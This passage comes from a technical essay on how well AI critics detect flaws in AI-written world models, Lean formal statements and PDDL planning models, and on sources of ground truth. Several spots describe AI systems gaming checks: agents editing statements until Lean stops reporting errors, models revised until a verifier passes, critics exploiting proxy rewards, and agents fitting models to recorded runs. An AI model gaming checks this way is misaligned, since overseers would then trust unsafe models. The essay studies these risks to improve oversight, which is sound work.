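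The proportions matter because critics are better at some kinds of fault than at others. If wₖ is the share of a world model's flaws that are of type k, and rₖ is the critic's recall on that type, its expected recall is

R = Σ wₖ rₖ

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic finds 80% of errors of commission and 30% of errors of omission. If 20% of the flaws are omissions, its expected recall is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.70

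If 70% of the flaws are omissions, it is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.45

The critic is equally skilled in both cases. Once omissions make up more than 60% of the flaws, it finds fewer than half of all the flaws, so the conclusion that critics find most flaws is false even though the critic does well on code.

Review also raises the proportion of omissions among the remaining flaws. For example, a draft might have 80 flaws of commission and 20 of omission. If a critic finds 64 of the first kind and 6 of the second, and someone corrects them, 14 of the remaining 30 flaws (47%) are omissions. A second critic with the same two rates, whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would find only 57% of what is left, compared with the first critic's 70%. Recall measured on fresh drafts therefore overstates what a critic would find in a model that has already been through several rounds of review.

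Reynolds describes a legal version of the same problem. Reviewers catch 90% of the defects in a pool of drafts from several AI systems. If the best systems mostly fail by leaving out a relevant case, and the worst by inventing citations that any reviewer would notice, then 90% overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch in the best systems' drafts. Readers can't correct for this when a study publishes only the average, so critic studies would be more useful here if they published recall for each type of fault.

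### When reweighting is valid

Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when it is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The natural step is to weight each age group's result by its share of New York's population:

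P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenters assign treatment x, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. The sum runs over the age groups. For critics, the treatment is the critic's review, the outcome is that it finds the flaw, and types of fault replace the age groups. Code and proofs replace Los Angeles, and world models replace New York.

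The calculation assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim then replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. If the relation between age and proficiency differs between the cities, people with the same proficiency may differ in age from one city to the other, and the results for each proficiency group no longer carry over.

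The label "omission" may cover different problems in code and in world models. A missing check in a program often leaves traces, because the specification mentions it or a neighbouring function performs it. The reservoir model may contain no sign that debris was left out. If critics rely on such traces to find omissions, their recall on omissions in code would overstate their recall on those in world models.

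Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list the conditions under which the results of medical and policy studies carry over to another population. Applied to critics, they are roughly these:

- **Exchangeability:** a critic is as likely to find a fault of a given type in a world model as in the code or proofs where researchers measured it. This is the fifth premise.
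- **Positivity:** every type of fault that occurs in world models also occurs in the tests.
- **Same treatment and same measurement:** the critic works in the same way in both settings, and "found" means the same thing.

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) applies the first two conditions to sensitivity, the medical term for recall, so they cover detection rates as well as treatment effects. The third condition matters in practice, since new instructions and a different answer order were enough to make two of Mahmud's critics miss several times as many bugs.

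The formula also needs the shares wₖ for world models, but flaws have no equivalent of the census that gives the ages of New Yorkers. A developer can count the flaws that reviewers have found, but this count will leave out the ones that are hard to find.

In medicine, exchangeability has failed even when the examiners and the type of "fault" were the same. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared stomach samples from patients in Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists looked for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* under the microscope, and a DNA test served as ground truth. The pathologists detected 96.2% of the infections in the Portuguese samples and 66.3% in the Mozambican ones, probably because the Mozambican samples contained fewer bacteria.

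Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, recommend evaluating a test on the population where doctors will use it. Similarly, Mahmud's critics missed real bugs more often than mutants. A flaw like (c), where each number is defensible and only the multiplication is wrong, may be hard to detect in the same way a light infection is.

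When exchangeability is in doubt, an analyst can still check how much the doubt matters. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) develops a method that recalculates the result as the assumption fails by varying amounts. A crude version works here. If 70% of the flaws are omissions, and recall is 0.80 on errors of commission but anywhere from 0 to 0.30 on omissions, overall recall lies between 0.24 and 0.45. That whole range is below half, so in this example the conclusion fails whatever the exact recall on omissions.

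The sixth premise would need separate support even if all these conditions held, because an author who selects flaws that critics miss lowers the critics' recall within every type of flaw.

### The case for transfer and the case against

A supporter of transfer can accept that representational faults are different and still expect critics to find many of them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. A critic can question an explicit assumption. In flaw (c), the multiplication is written out, so a critic can ask why storms and power failures should be independent without consulting storm records. In flaw (d), the range of inflows has an upper limit, and a critic can ask where it came from. Critics of proofs already use a similar skill when they object to steps that lack a justification.

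The verified systems also give this view some support. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly in interface components of a few hundred lines, so a reviewer who knew where to look would have had little to read. The team's testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, but the team built it knowing about those bugs, so this figure does not estimate its recall on new ones.

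Developers could also make world models easier to criticise. Rushby suggests writing them as simple constraints instead of detailed simulations. For a car's brakes, a maximum stopping distance is easier to check against reality than equations for the exact deceleration at each moment.

The most serious objection is about positivity. The tests of critics on code and proofs contain almost no representational faults, so the critics' recall on those faults is unknown, and reweighting the results cannot estimate it. Flaw (b) shows why recall could be low. Because the debris is missing from the model, a critic has no written assumption to question unless the model states that its list of failures is complete. Rushby suspected that it would be much harder to justify a claim to have identified all the hazards than to justify what people do claim to know.

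The conclusion may also be too weak for its purpose. Any one of flaws (a), (b) and (c) is enough to push the risk of overflow above the limit, so finding most of them does not make the reservoir safe. If a critic had a 70% chance of finding each of the four flaws, independently of the others, it would find all four only 24% of the time. At 45% each, that falls to 4%.

The argument for transfer is fairly strong for internal faults, plausible for doubtful assumptions that are explicit in the model, and weak for things the modeller never thought of.

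Researchers could get better evidence without repairing the chain of premises. Reynolds points out that a law firm can sample its own requests and measure the defects in its finished memos without first showing that the AI model reasons well about law in general. Similarly, researchers could give critics world models with known flaws and count how many flaws the critics find. They would not need to assume that flaws in code resemble flaws in world models, but they would still have to show that their test flaws resemble the ones modellers make.

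## The closest evidence: critics of formal statements and planning models

The argument for transfer assumes that flaws are no harder to find in a world model than in a program or a proof. Tests on models of rivers or power grids would check this best, but the closest substantial evidence comes from formal theorem statements and planning models. A formal theorem statement is a translation from ordinary language, written by a mathematician or an AI system. A planning model describes the actions available to a robot or other agent and what each action changes.

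Formal statements and planning models can both pass every automatic check and still be wrong, just as the reservoir model passed its verifier. Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A planner, a program that searches a planning model for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, does not check whether the model describes those actions correctly.

A formal statement only has to match a sentence in a textbook, and a planning model usually has to match a written description, whereas a model of a river has to match the river itself. A critic can therefore confirm many faults in formal statements and planning models without measuring anything in the world. But the source texts leave out a lot of common knowledge that the critic often needs.

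### Two flaws that pass the automatic checks

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of it. In the correct one, K is a nonempty compact set, f is a continuous function, and the conclusion is

∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

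In words, there is a point x in K where f is at least as large as at every point of K. Another version swaps the order:

∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

Now x may depend on y, so we can choose x = y and the claim is trivially true. An automatic prover could prove it easily, and the proof would be correct but have nothing to do with maxima.

The remaining version omits the condition that K is nonempty. This makes the statement false, because f can't reach a maximum on an empty set, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The ordinary sentence also leaves the condition out, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a critic that compared the two texts phrase by phrase would find nothing missing.

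Such mistakes happen in practice. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

Planning models are closer to world models because they describe how actions change an environment. Researchers usually write them in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, where each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and effects. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, include a model of a robot that moves around a grid with locked doors. Slightly simplified, its action for unlocking a door is:

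- **Preconditions:** the robot is next to the door, the door is locked, the key has the same shape as the lock, and the robot is holding the key.
- **Effects:** the door is open and no longer locked.

If someone deletes the condition that the robot must hold the key to open a door, the model still runs, but the planner can return plans in which the robot opens a door while the key is in another room.

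The benchmark has two descriptions of this model. The detailed one states that the robot must hold the key, so the deletion contradicts the document and is an internal fault. The short one states only that the robot can unlock a door using a key of a specific shape, so a critic has to infer from general knowledge about keys that the robot must hold it. The actions for picking up and putting down keys provide a clue, since they also refer to holding them.

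### How well AI systems write them

Many studies measure how well AI systems write formal statements and planning models. Their results show how many flaws there are for critics to find, and what kinds, but not how well critics find them.

Hu and colleagues asked 16 language models to write planning models from short descriptions that deliberately left out the preconditions and effects. DeepSeek-R1 did best. Its planning models ran in 72% of cases, or 89% after up to three rounds of correcting syntax errors. Even then, they scored only 65% on preconditions and 67% on effects, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous ones. Most of the errors the team examined from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. Scores rose when the descriptions spelled these out.

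*SPAR* (2025), which generates planning models for drones, reports similar evidence. Plans from a correct reference model ran in the AI-written models more often than plans from the AI-written models ran in the reference model, as we'd expect if the AI-written models allow too much, for example because preconditions are missing. A safety proof is still valid if the model overstates what the environment can do, but here the model would overstate what the robot can do.

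Translation is easier when the source is already explicit. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that six models correctly translated video game testers' goals more than 92% of the time.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent produced a statement that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed, in 87.2% of cases, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful to the original. Human reviewers read the 67 statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and confirmed an error in 54.

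Access to Lean's error messages caused part of this gap. Averaged over several versions of the agent, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop can easily change a statement's meaning. An AI system might do the same when it revises a world model until the verifier passes it.

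Newer models write much better statements. When the models had one attempt and no tools, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's statements compiled, as did 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each model.

### Critics of planning models

Hu and colleagues also ran a small test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote planning models, and human annotators and a language model critic independently checked them for errors of meaning. The critic's instructions listed missing preconditions among the errors to look for, and gave the example of unlocking a door without holding the key.

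The critic caught 45% of the faulty planning models, and only 56% of the models it flagged were faulty. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, barely above the 0 expected by chance. For example, a critic that flagged 9 of 20 faulty models and 7 of 20 correct ones would get these figures.

The test dates from February 2025, and no one appears to have repeated it with a current model. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses newer critics, including GPT-5.5, but they check problem files, which describe a starting situation and a goal, not what the actions do.

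*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026), the closest recent study, measures how well AI models repair faulty planning models. It used 12 planning models from planning competitions. Earlier researchers had altered these models by adding or removing preconditions and effects at random. An AI model received a faulty planning model, with no description of its intended behavior, and proposed edits. An edit counted as correct if it reversed one of the planted changes.

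In a second version of the task, the AI model also received test plans. Some should reach their goal in the repaired planning model, and others should fail at a particular step. The table shows some of the results, with the AI models released in 2026 set to reason for longer than usual. Precision is the share of proposed edits that were correct.

| Repairer | Test plans supplied | Precision | Recall | Test plans satisfied |
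|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional repair program | Yes | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 48% | 38% | 27% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | No | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | Yes | 94% | 76% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | No | 61% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Yes | 85% | 83% | 92% |

GPT-4o, which is about as old as the critic in Text2World, also did poorly here, while GLM 5.2 found more than twice as many of the planted changes. Current critics would therefore probably do better than Text2World's 45% on planning models, but the two tasks differ too much to estimate the improvement.

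Giving the AI models the test plans mainly helped them satisfy those plans. With the plans, DeepSeek V4 Pro also proposed far fewer wrong edits, but both models found fewer of the planted changes. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that many long plans are difficult to reason about at once and can exceed the amount of text a model can take in. The best average for satisfying test plans was 92%, but it includes one domain out of 12 where DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied only 6% of them.

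The conventional program searches for the smallest set of edits that satisfies all the tests. It always finds one, but it recovers only 41% of the planted changes because many different edits can satisfy the same tests. The AI models have an advantage because they understand names such as "unlock" and "holding". The study left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading.

GLM 5.2 missed 17% of the planted changes, whereas the critics in Mahmud's hardware study missed 1.8% of the mutants. One likely reason is that the hardware critics had a written specification and GLM 5.2 had none. The comparison suggests that even simple flaws in a world model are harder to find without a specification of what the model should do.

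In other respects the repair task was easier than reviewing a world model. The planning domains are public, so the AI models may have seen correct versions in training. Every planning model was faulty, so the study cannot show how often a critic would object to a correct one. The rules also limited repairs to concepts already in the model. A repairer could restore the condition that the robot holds the key, but adding debris to the reservoir model would require a new concept.

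### Critics of Lean statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems, some in several variants, that researchers use to test AI provers. They first ran ordinary, non-AI programs to look for known traps. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if both are natural numbers. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else.

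These programs reported 4,833 possible defects in about 10,000 problems. For 398 of them, there was a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The team recommends running such checks first, because they take little computation and always give the same answer, and leaving differences of meaning to AI critics and then to people.

The team tested the AI critics on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error separately. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 91% but a precision of only 24%, so about three out of four errors it reported were false alarms. These figures and its overall accuracy of 55% imply that it reported an error in roughly half of the cases that had none.

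Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, varied a lot by type of error. It was 0.54 for wrong definitions and 0.48 for specification errors, such as missing conditions, but only 0.15 for other mistranslations and 0.10 for errors in the original problem. F1 also depends on how common each type is in the sample, so the scores don't translate directly into recall.

The condition missing from a formal statement is often written in the original problem, where the critic can see it, so the relatively good score for specification errors doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that omissions are hard to find. For example, one Lean statement in the audit left out the requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional, although the textbook exercise states it. GPT-5.2 did worst when the original problem was itself wrong. A faithful translation then repeats the error,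 and comparing it with the original doesn't reveal the mistake. A reservoir model that agrees with an outdated data sheet has much the same problem.

#### Training a critic

In *CriticLean* (2025), Peng, Yao and colleagues trained critics to judge whether Lean statements match the original problems. Their training data included 4,000 statements with feedback from human experts, and they used reinforcement learning to reward a critic for agreeing with the experts' verdicts. They tested critics on 250 correct and 250 incorrect statements.

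Training a 32-billion-parameter model raised its recall from 75.2% to 85.6%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 4.0% to 11.6%, so some of the improvement came from the model rejecting statements more readily. Fifty of the incorrect statements didn't compile, and the test included the compiler's error messages for them. If the trained critic caught all 50, its recall on the other incorrect statements was 82%.

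Skill at writing Lean proofs did not help much. One version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model built to write such proofs, flagged 23.6% of the incorrect statements and the same share of the correct ones, which is no better than chance.

An imperfect critic was still useful as a filter. On 50 problems, an AI translator got 38% right in one attempt. This rose to 54% when it retried until the statement compiled, and to 84% when it retried until the trained critic also approved.

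#### Comparing the critics

Mohammad and Sheikh planted errors in Lean statements with mechanical rules and asked an AI judge to find them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each statement with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the review. The table compares these critics with those in the other two studies.

| Critic | Study | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
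| GPT-4o | Peng and colleagues | 40.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peng and colleagues | 82.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained 32-billion-parameter critic | Peng and colleagues | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| AI judge | Mohammad and Sheikh | 63.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2, by type of error | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 91% | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhang and colleagues | 82.5% | 33% |

The last row comes from only 69 statements, all of which GPT-5.2 had rejected. The critic found 47 of the 57 errors that a majority of human reviewers had confirmed, and flagged 4 of the 12 statements that the majority considered faithful. Lean confirmed that two of those four contained errors the majority had missed.

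Most of these statements are only a few lines long, but the critics still missed more than nearly all of Mahmud's critics did on hardware modules. This counts against the assumption that a flaw is equally easy to find wherever it occurs. Even short, formal statements were not easy to check, because the critic also had to judge what someone meant.

Formal tools can make up some of the difference. Mohammad and Sheikh had an AI model write test claims that should or should not follow from the intended theorem, and used Lean to check them against the formal statement. For example, if the formal statement of a theorem about continuous functions leaves out the requirement of a closed interval, the function 1/x between 0 and 1 exposes the mistake. This method caught 89.6% of the planted errors, with the same false alarm rate as the AI judge.

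#### When the authors improve

A critic's objections can become less reliable even if the critic doesn't change. When GPT-5.2 judged the statements written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled. Review found that only 4 of these were translation errors. GPT-5.2 often objected to correct statements written in an unusual way.

False alarms also outnumbered real finds in the hardware example where most modules were correct, and Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let e be the share of an author's statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the critic accepts, and f its false alarm rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

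e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a critic misses 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the statements are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but that falls to 8% if only 1% are wrong. An engineer reviewing a world model with few errors could therefore spend most of the time on false alarms, even if the critic had seemed reliable on rough drafts.

Recall can also fall when a critic has already helped to select the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared an automated judge with human experts on translations of competition problems. When the translator Herald had one attempt at each problem, the judge passed 50% of the statements and the experts passed 55%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge passed 97.5% and the experts only 62.7%.

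So 37.3% of the statements were wrong, and the judge can have rejected at most 2.5% of all statements, which puts its recall at 7% or less. This is probably because, with enough attempts, a wrong statement eventually comes up that the judge misses, even though nobody is trying to deceive it. A developer who uses a critic to choose between drafts of a world model should therefore measure recall again on the drafts the critic selects, preferably with a different critic.

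### Flaws that depend on context

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest and most demanding of these tests. Critics received Lean statements with the relevant textbook passages and definitions. They had to match each part of a Lean statement with the corresponding text and mark the wrong parts.

In one example, the Lean version of a textbook theorem about vector spaces covers only complex numbers. An earlier passage in the textbook states that its symbol F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, but without that passage the Lean version looks reasonable. The experts who compiled the original collection released this version as correct, and others later fixed it.

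GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models at identifying defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. These figures imply that it found the defect in about 71% of the items with just one. If it found each defect independently at that rate, it would find both in about half of the items with two. The models often merged separate parts of a statement, so the scoring may explain some of the gap between this estimate and the actual result. Even so, it would be optimistic to assume that a critic's chances of finding each of the reservoir's flaws are independent.

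The critic, GPT-6 Astra, also failed to match 68.6% of the defective parts that involved context outside the statement with the right passage. This is the most direct evidence here, and it suggests that flaws are harder to find in their original context, even when the critic has all the relevant text.

Feng and colleagues then removed the textbook context and the stated assumptions from 146 items. For 85 of these, the remaining text was no longer enough to decide whether the Lean statement was faithful, so the correct answer was to say so. The best critic did this for only 28.2% of the 85, and the models often gave a definite verdict instead.

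A critic of the reservoir model would face the same situation with flaw (c). The useful response would be to request records of power failures, but current critics may too often approve or reject the independence assumption without them.

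## What decides whether a criticism is right

Suppose a critic reports that debris can jam the reservoir gate, and the model's author replies that it can't. People can usually settle a dispute like this about a program by running it, and one about a proof by asking a mathematician or, if the proof is formal, using a proof checker. Studies of code and mathematics rely on this kind of ground truth to train critics, score them and settle disputes between critics and authors.

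OpenAI used contractors' descriptions of planted bugs for training, while Mahmud used simulation for scoring. A programmer who receives a failing test case has little left to dispute.

A source of ground truth can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. Planted flaws work well for training and scoring critics, but they don't help when a critic reports a flaw that nobody planted. In Barkallah and colleagues' study, critics reported errors in research papers that matched no published correction, and there was no way to tell from the corrections whether the critics were wrong or had found new errors.

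### What test cases provide

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) show how useful good test cases can be. They asked AI agents to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input. The team made the specifications executable so that a computer can check them against concrete cases.

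There are four kinds of test. In the paper's simplest example, a program has to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and return −1 if the number is absent:

| Kind of test | Example | Mistake that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input, to accept | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requiring every number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input, to reject | The list 3, 2, 3 | Forgetting that the list must be sorted |
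| Correct output, to accept | −1 in a search for 24 | Forgetting that the number may be absent |
| Wrong output, to reject | Position 3 in a search for 20 | Accepting any position of 20 instead of the first |

The website's official tests consist of valid inputs and correct outputs, so they only expose specifications that are too strict. The tests for specifications that are too loose come mainly from "hacks", which are inputs that one contestant submits to try to break another's program after it has passed the official tests. If the website rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer.

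These extra tests made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed every test of valid inputs and correct outputs on 77% of the problems, but passed all four kinds of test on only 58%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, the figures were 82% and 78%. In one problem, a program must pair up numbers so that no pair has a common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. A verifier using that specification could have certified a program that gives wrong answers.

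Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. Tests had proved 191 of them wrong, and the judge passed 49 of these, or 26%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed every test. We can be confident that the judge was wrong about the 49, because each one fails on a concrete case that anyone can check. It may have been right to reject some of the 26 that passed, since a finite set of tests can miss errors.

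A few dozen tests of each kind exposed nearly all the faulty specifications that the full set exposed, so adding more tests of the same kinds would probably expose few others. But we can't tell from this how many errors remain that no contestant thought to exploit.

### What happens without test cases

No contests produce tests for models of reservoirs, but an AI system could write them. Cunha and Macedo (2025) tried this in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* for 43 requirements such as "only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 wrote six tests for each requirement, and 96% of them were valid. The researchers then generated test sets of various sizes and ran them on thousands of wrong specifications written by people, many of them students. On average, two tests per requirement missed 38% of the wrong specifications, and ten tests missed 6%. These averages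 exclude requirements for which any test was invalid.

The invalid tests clustered around a few ambiguous requirements. Over three runs, 14 tests contradicted the correct specification, and nine of these concerned the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had done, while the correct specification meant professors who teach a course together. Cunha and Macedo could identify the invalid tests because they had the correct specifications. Without those, a failed test would not show whether the specification or the test was wrong.

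The problem is worse for a world model. An AI-written test might require the model to allow an inflow of 600 cubic metres per second, but the test is only as reliable as the AI's beliefs about the river. It is another criticism that someone still has to check.

Without test cases or a good substitute, all three uses of ground truth suffer:

- **Training:** Developers have to reward critics for something else, such as persuading a human rater or satisfying an automatic tool, and AI models can learn to exploit such rewards. *TLA-Prover* (2026) describes this risk for models that write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes from step to step. A model checker, which searches the states a system can reach for violations, will pass a property that is trivially true. The method therefore also uses mutants to rule such properties out.
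- **Scoring:** Researchers can't calculate recall if they don't know how many flaws there are, and can't count false alarms if they don't know which complaints are false.
- **Settling disputes:** The outcome may depend on who argues better or who has more authority. An AI author and an AI critic can both argue very well for a false claim about debris.

### Comparing a model with recorded runs

The strongest substitute is to compare the model with the system it describes. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SysMoBench* for AI-written TLA+ models of 11 pieces of real software. They added logging to the software, ran it, and checked whether the model allowed each recorded sequence of steps. They also checked whether the model kept properties that the real system should have, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock. They chose not to use AI judges, which they found unreliable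 and hard to interpret.

In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model of a simple lock that matched every type of recorded action. On a more complicated program, which keeps copies of a database consistent across several machines, its best model matched only 15% of the types. The models that three other AI systems wrote for this program had too many errors to be compared with recorded runs.

According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, newer leading AI models average about 46% on this comparison, though their syntax is nearly perfect. They often describe the textbook version of a system instead of the real one. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model Claude Sonnet wrote kept both votes, as many textbook models do, so it reached states that the real program never enters. A textbook model of a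 reservoir gate might also look convincing until someone compared it with the operator's log.

Specula, an agent built for this kind of modelling, has since achieved full scores on the same tasks. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can cheat by adjusting a model until it fits the recorded runs, so Specula also uses a model checker to reject models that reach invalid states. When the model checker finds a possible bug, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real software and reports it only if it succeeds. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems this way. The team has reported 89 to developers, who have confirmed 68 so far.

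A safety proof carries over to the real system if the model allows everything the system can do. A single recorded event that the model forbids shows that the model doesn't meet this condition. For example, one jam caused by debris in the operator's log would establish flaw (b). A model that allowed everything would pass every such comparison, but the safety proof would fail, so the model would be no use to the developer.

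Recorded runs can't show whether a model is right about things that haven't happened. In one of the lock comparisons, the recording had no result for a certain operation because the software never performed it. A programmer can run the software again and make it perform the operation. The reservoir's operator can open the gate on a dry day and time it, but can't cause a severe storm.

### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

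Many criticisms concern how often something happens, which no single event can settle. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) converts such criticisms into statistical tests. A language model reads the world model, written as a probabilistic program, and a description of the available data. It then proposes test statistics, which are numbers that are calculated from a dataset and might reveal a mismatch between the world model and the data. For flaw (c), a good statistic would be the number of power failures on days of heavy rain.

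The world model then generates m artificial datasets, and a program calculates the statistic T for each of them and for the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets where T is at least as large as in the real data:

p = (number of artificial datasets with T ≥ T_real) / m

A very small p-value means the real data would be surprising if the model were right. A critic that proposes many statistics will eventually find a surprising one by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence when more statistics are proposed.

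Suppose the reservoir's records cover 146 days of heavy rain, and the model sets the probability of a power failure at 0.001 per day, whatever the weather. If the power failed on two of the 146 days, the p-value is about 0.01. That would be fairly convincing if the critic had proposed only this statistic. If it had proposed 24, as in some of the experiments, the usual threshold of 0.05 would fall to 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and the criticism would not pass. If the power failed on three days, the p-value would be about 0.0005, and the criticism would pass even at the lower threshold.

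Li and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew whether the model was wrong. For example, they generated data with many extreme values and paired it with a model under which such values are rare. The rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen threshold, so a developer can set the rate in advance, which none of the critics of code and proofs allows. At the same rate of false alarms, the method also found more real mismatches than a standard check of the mean and variance.

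In another example, the team generated data on radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The radon model left out which floor each measurement came from, and the dataset included two irrelevant variables as decoys. Of 20 criticisms, five passed the statistical test, and four of these correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. The fifth described a real mismatch but not its cause. A language model that criticised the radon model without statistical tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added the decoys too.

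Later work builds on the same idea. *auto-psych* (2026) uses it to criticise models of human behaviour, and requires the critic to commit to its test statistics before running them. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) checks whether the uncertainty stated by AI-written probabilistic programs is statistically sound, because a program that runs and returns numbers can still be badly wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also designs new experiments, which helps when the existing data can't show whether a criticism is right.

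These methods need data on the disputed quantity. If nobody recorded debris, no statistic can directly show that the model omits it, although unexplained gate failures might hint at the omission. The methods also have to change for the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which may give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The data would then refute the model only if they were unlikely under every probability in the range. A model with wide ranges is therefore harder to refute, which is reasonable because its predictions are less specific.

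### How much data a rare event needs

For rare disasters, the main obstacle is the amount of data. Suppose a reservoir has never overflowed in n years, and let p be the yearly probability of overflow, assumed constant and independent from year to year. The probability of seeing no overflow in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any larger p would make such a clean record even less likely. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

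p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A century without overflow therefore shows only, at this level of confidence, that the yearly probability is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without overflow, or about 47,000 years with one overflow.

Pooling records from similar dams can help, because a thousand dams provide 30,000 dam-years of records in 30 years. But the dams have to be similar in the ways that matter, and their records are not independent, because a single storm can hit many of them at once.

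Engineers usually avoid the problem by splitting a rare event into more common ones. The reservoir model does this when it multiplies the probability of a severe storm by that of a power failure. Records can support each probability separately, but they give much less support for multiplying them, the step that flaw (c) concerns. To keep the risk of overflow within the limit, the power must fail in at most 1% of severe storms. Showing this directly would require about 300 severe storms without a power failure, which at one severe storm per century would again take 30,000 years.

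Splitting the event into parts reduces the data we need only if we assume that the parts are independent, or that lesser storms are a good guide to severe ones. A critic who questions either assumption may be right, but the reservoir's own records may never be enough to confirm it.

### Expert judgement and monitoring

Experts can use knowledge that isn't in the records. An engineer who has worked on other dams may know that debris jams gates, and her word could be enough to establish that flaw (b) is a real omission, but perhaps not that it makes the system unsafe. The model already puts the overflow risk at 0.00001 a year, which leaves 0.00009 for debris. With one severe storm per century, the system stays within the limit if debris jams the gate in fewer than 0.9% of severe storms. The engineer may be quite sure that jams happen but unable to say whether they happen in 0.5% of severe storms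 or 5%.

Experts can also disagree about whether a difference is an error. In *SysMoBench*, two experts compared AI-written models with human-written ones for nine systems and found that the AI-written ones sometimes left out variables or actions and sometimes added details, especially where the two models described the system at different levels of detail. Whether a missing detail matters depends on what the model is for, so comparing an AI-written model with an expert's doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

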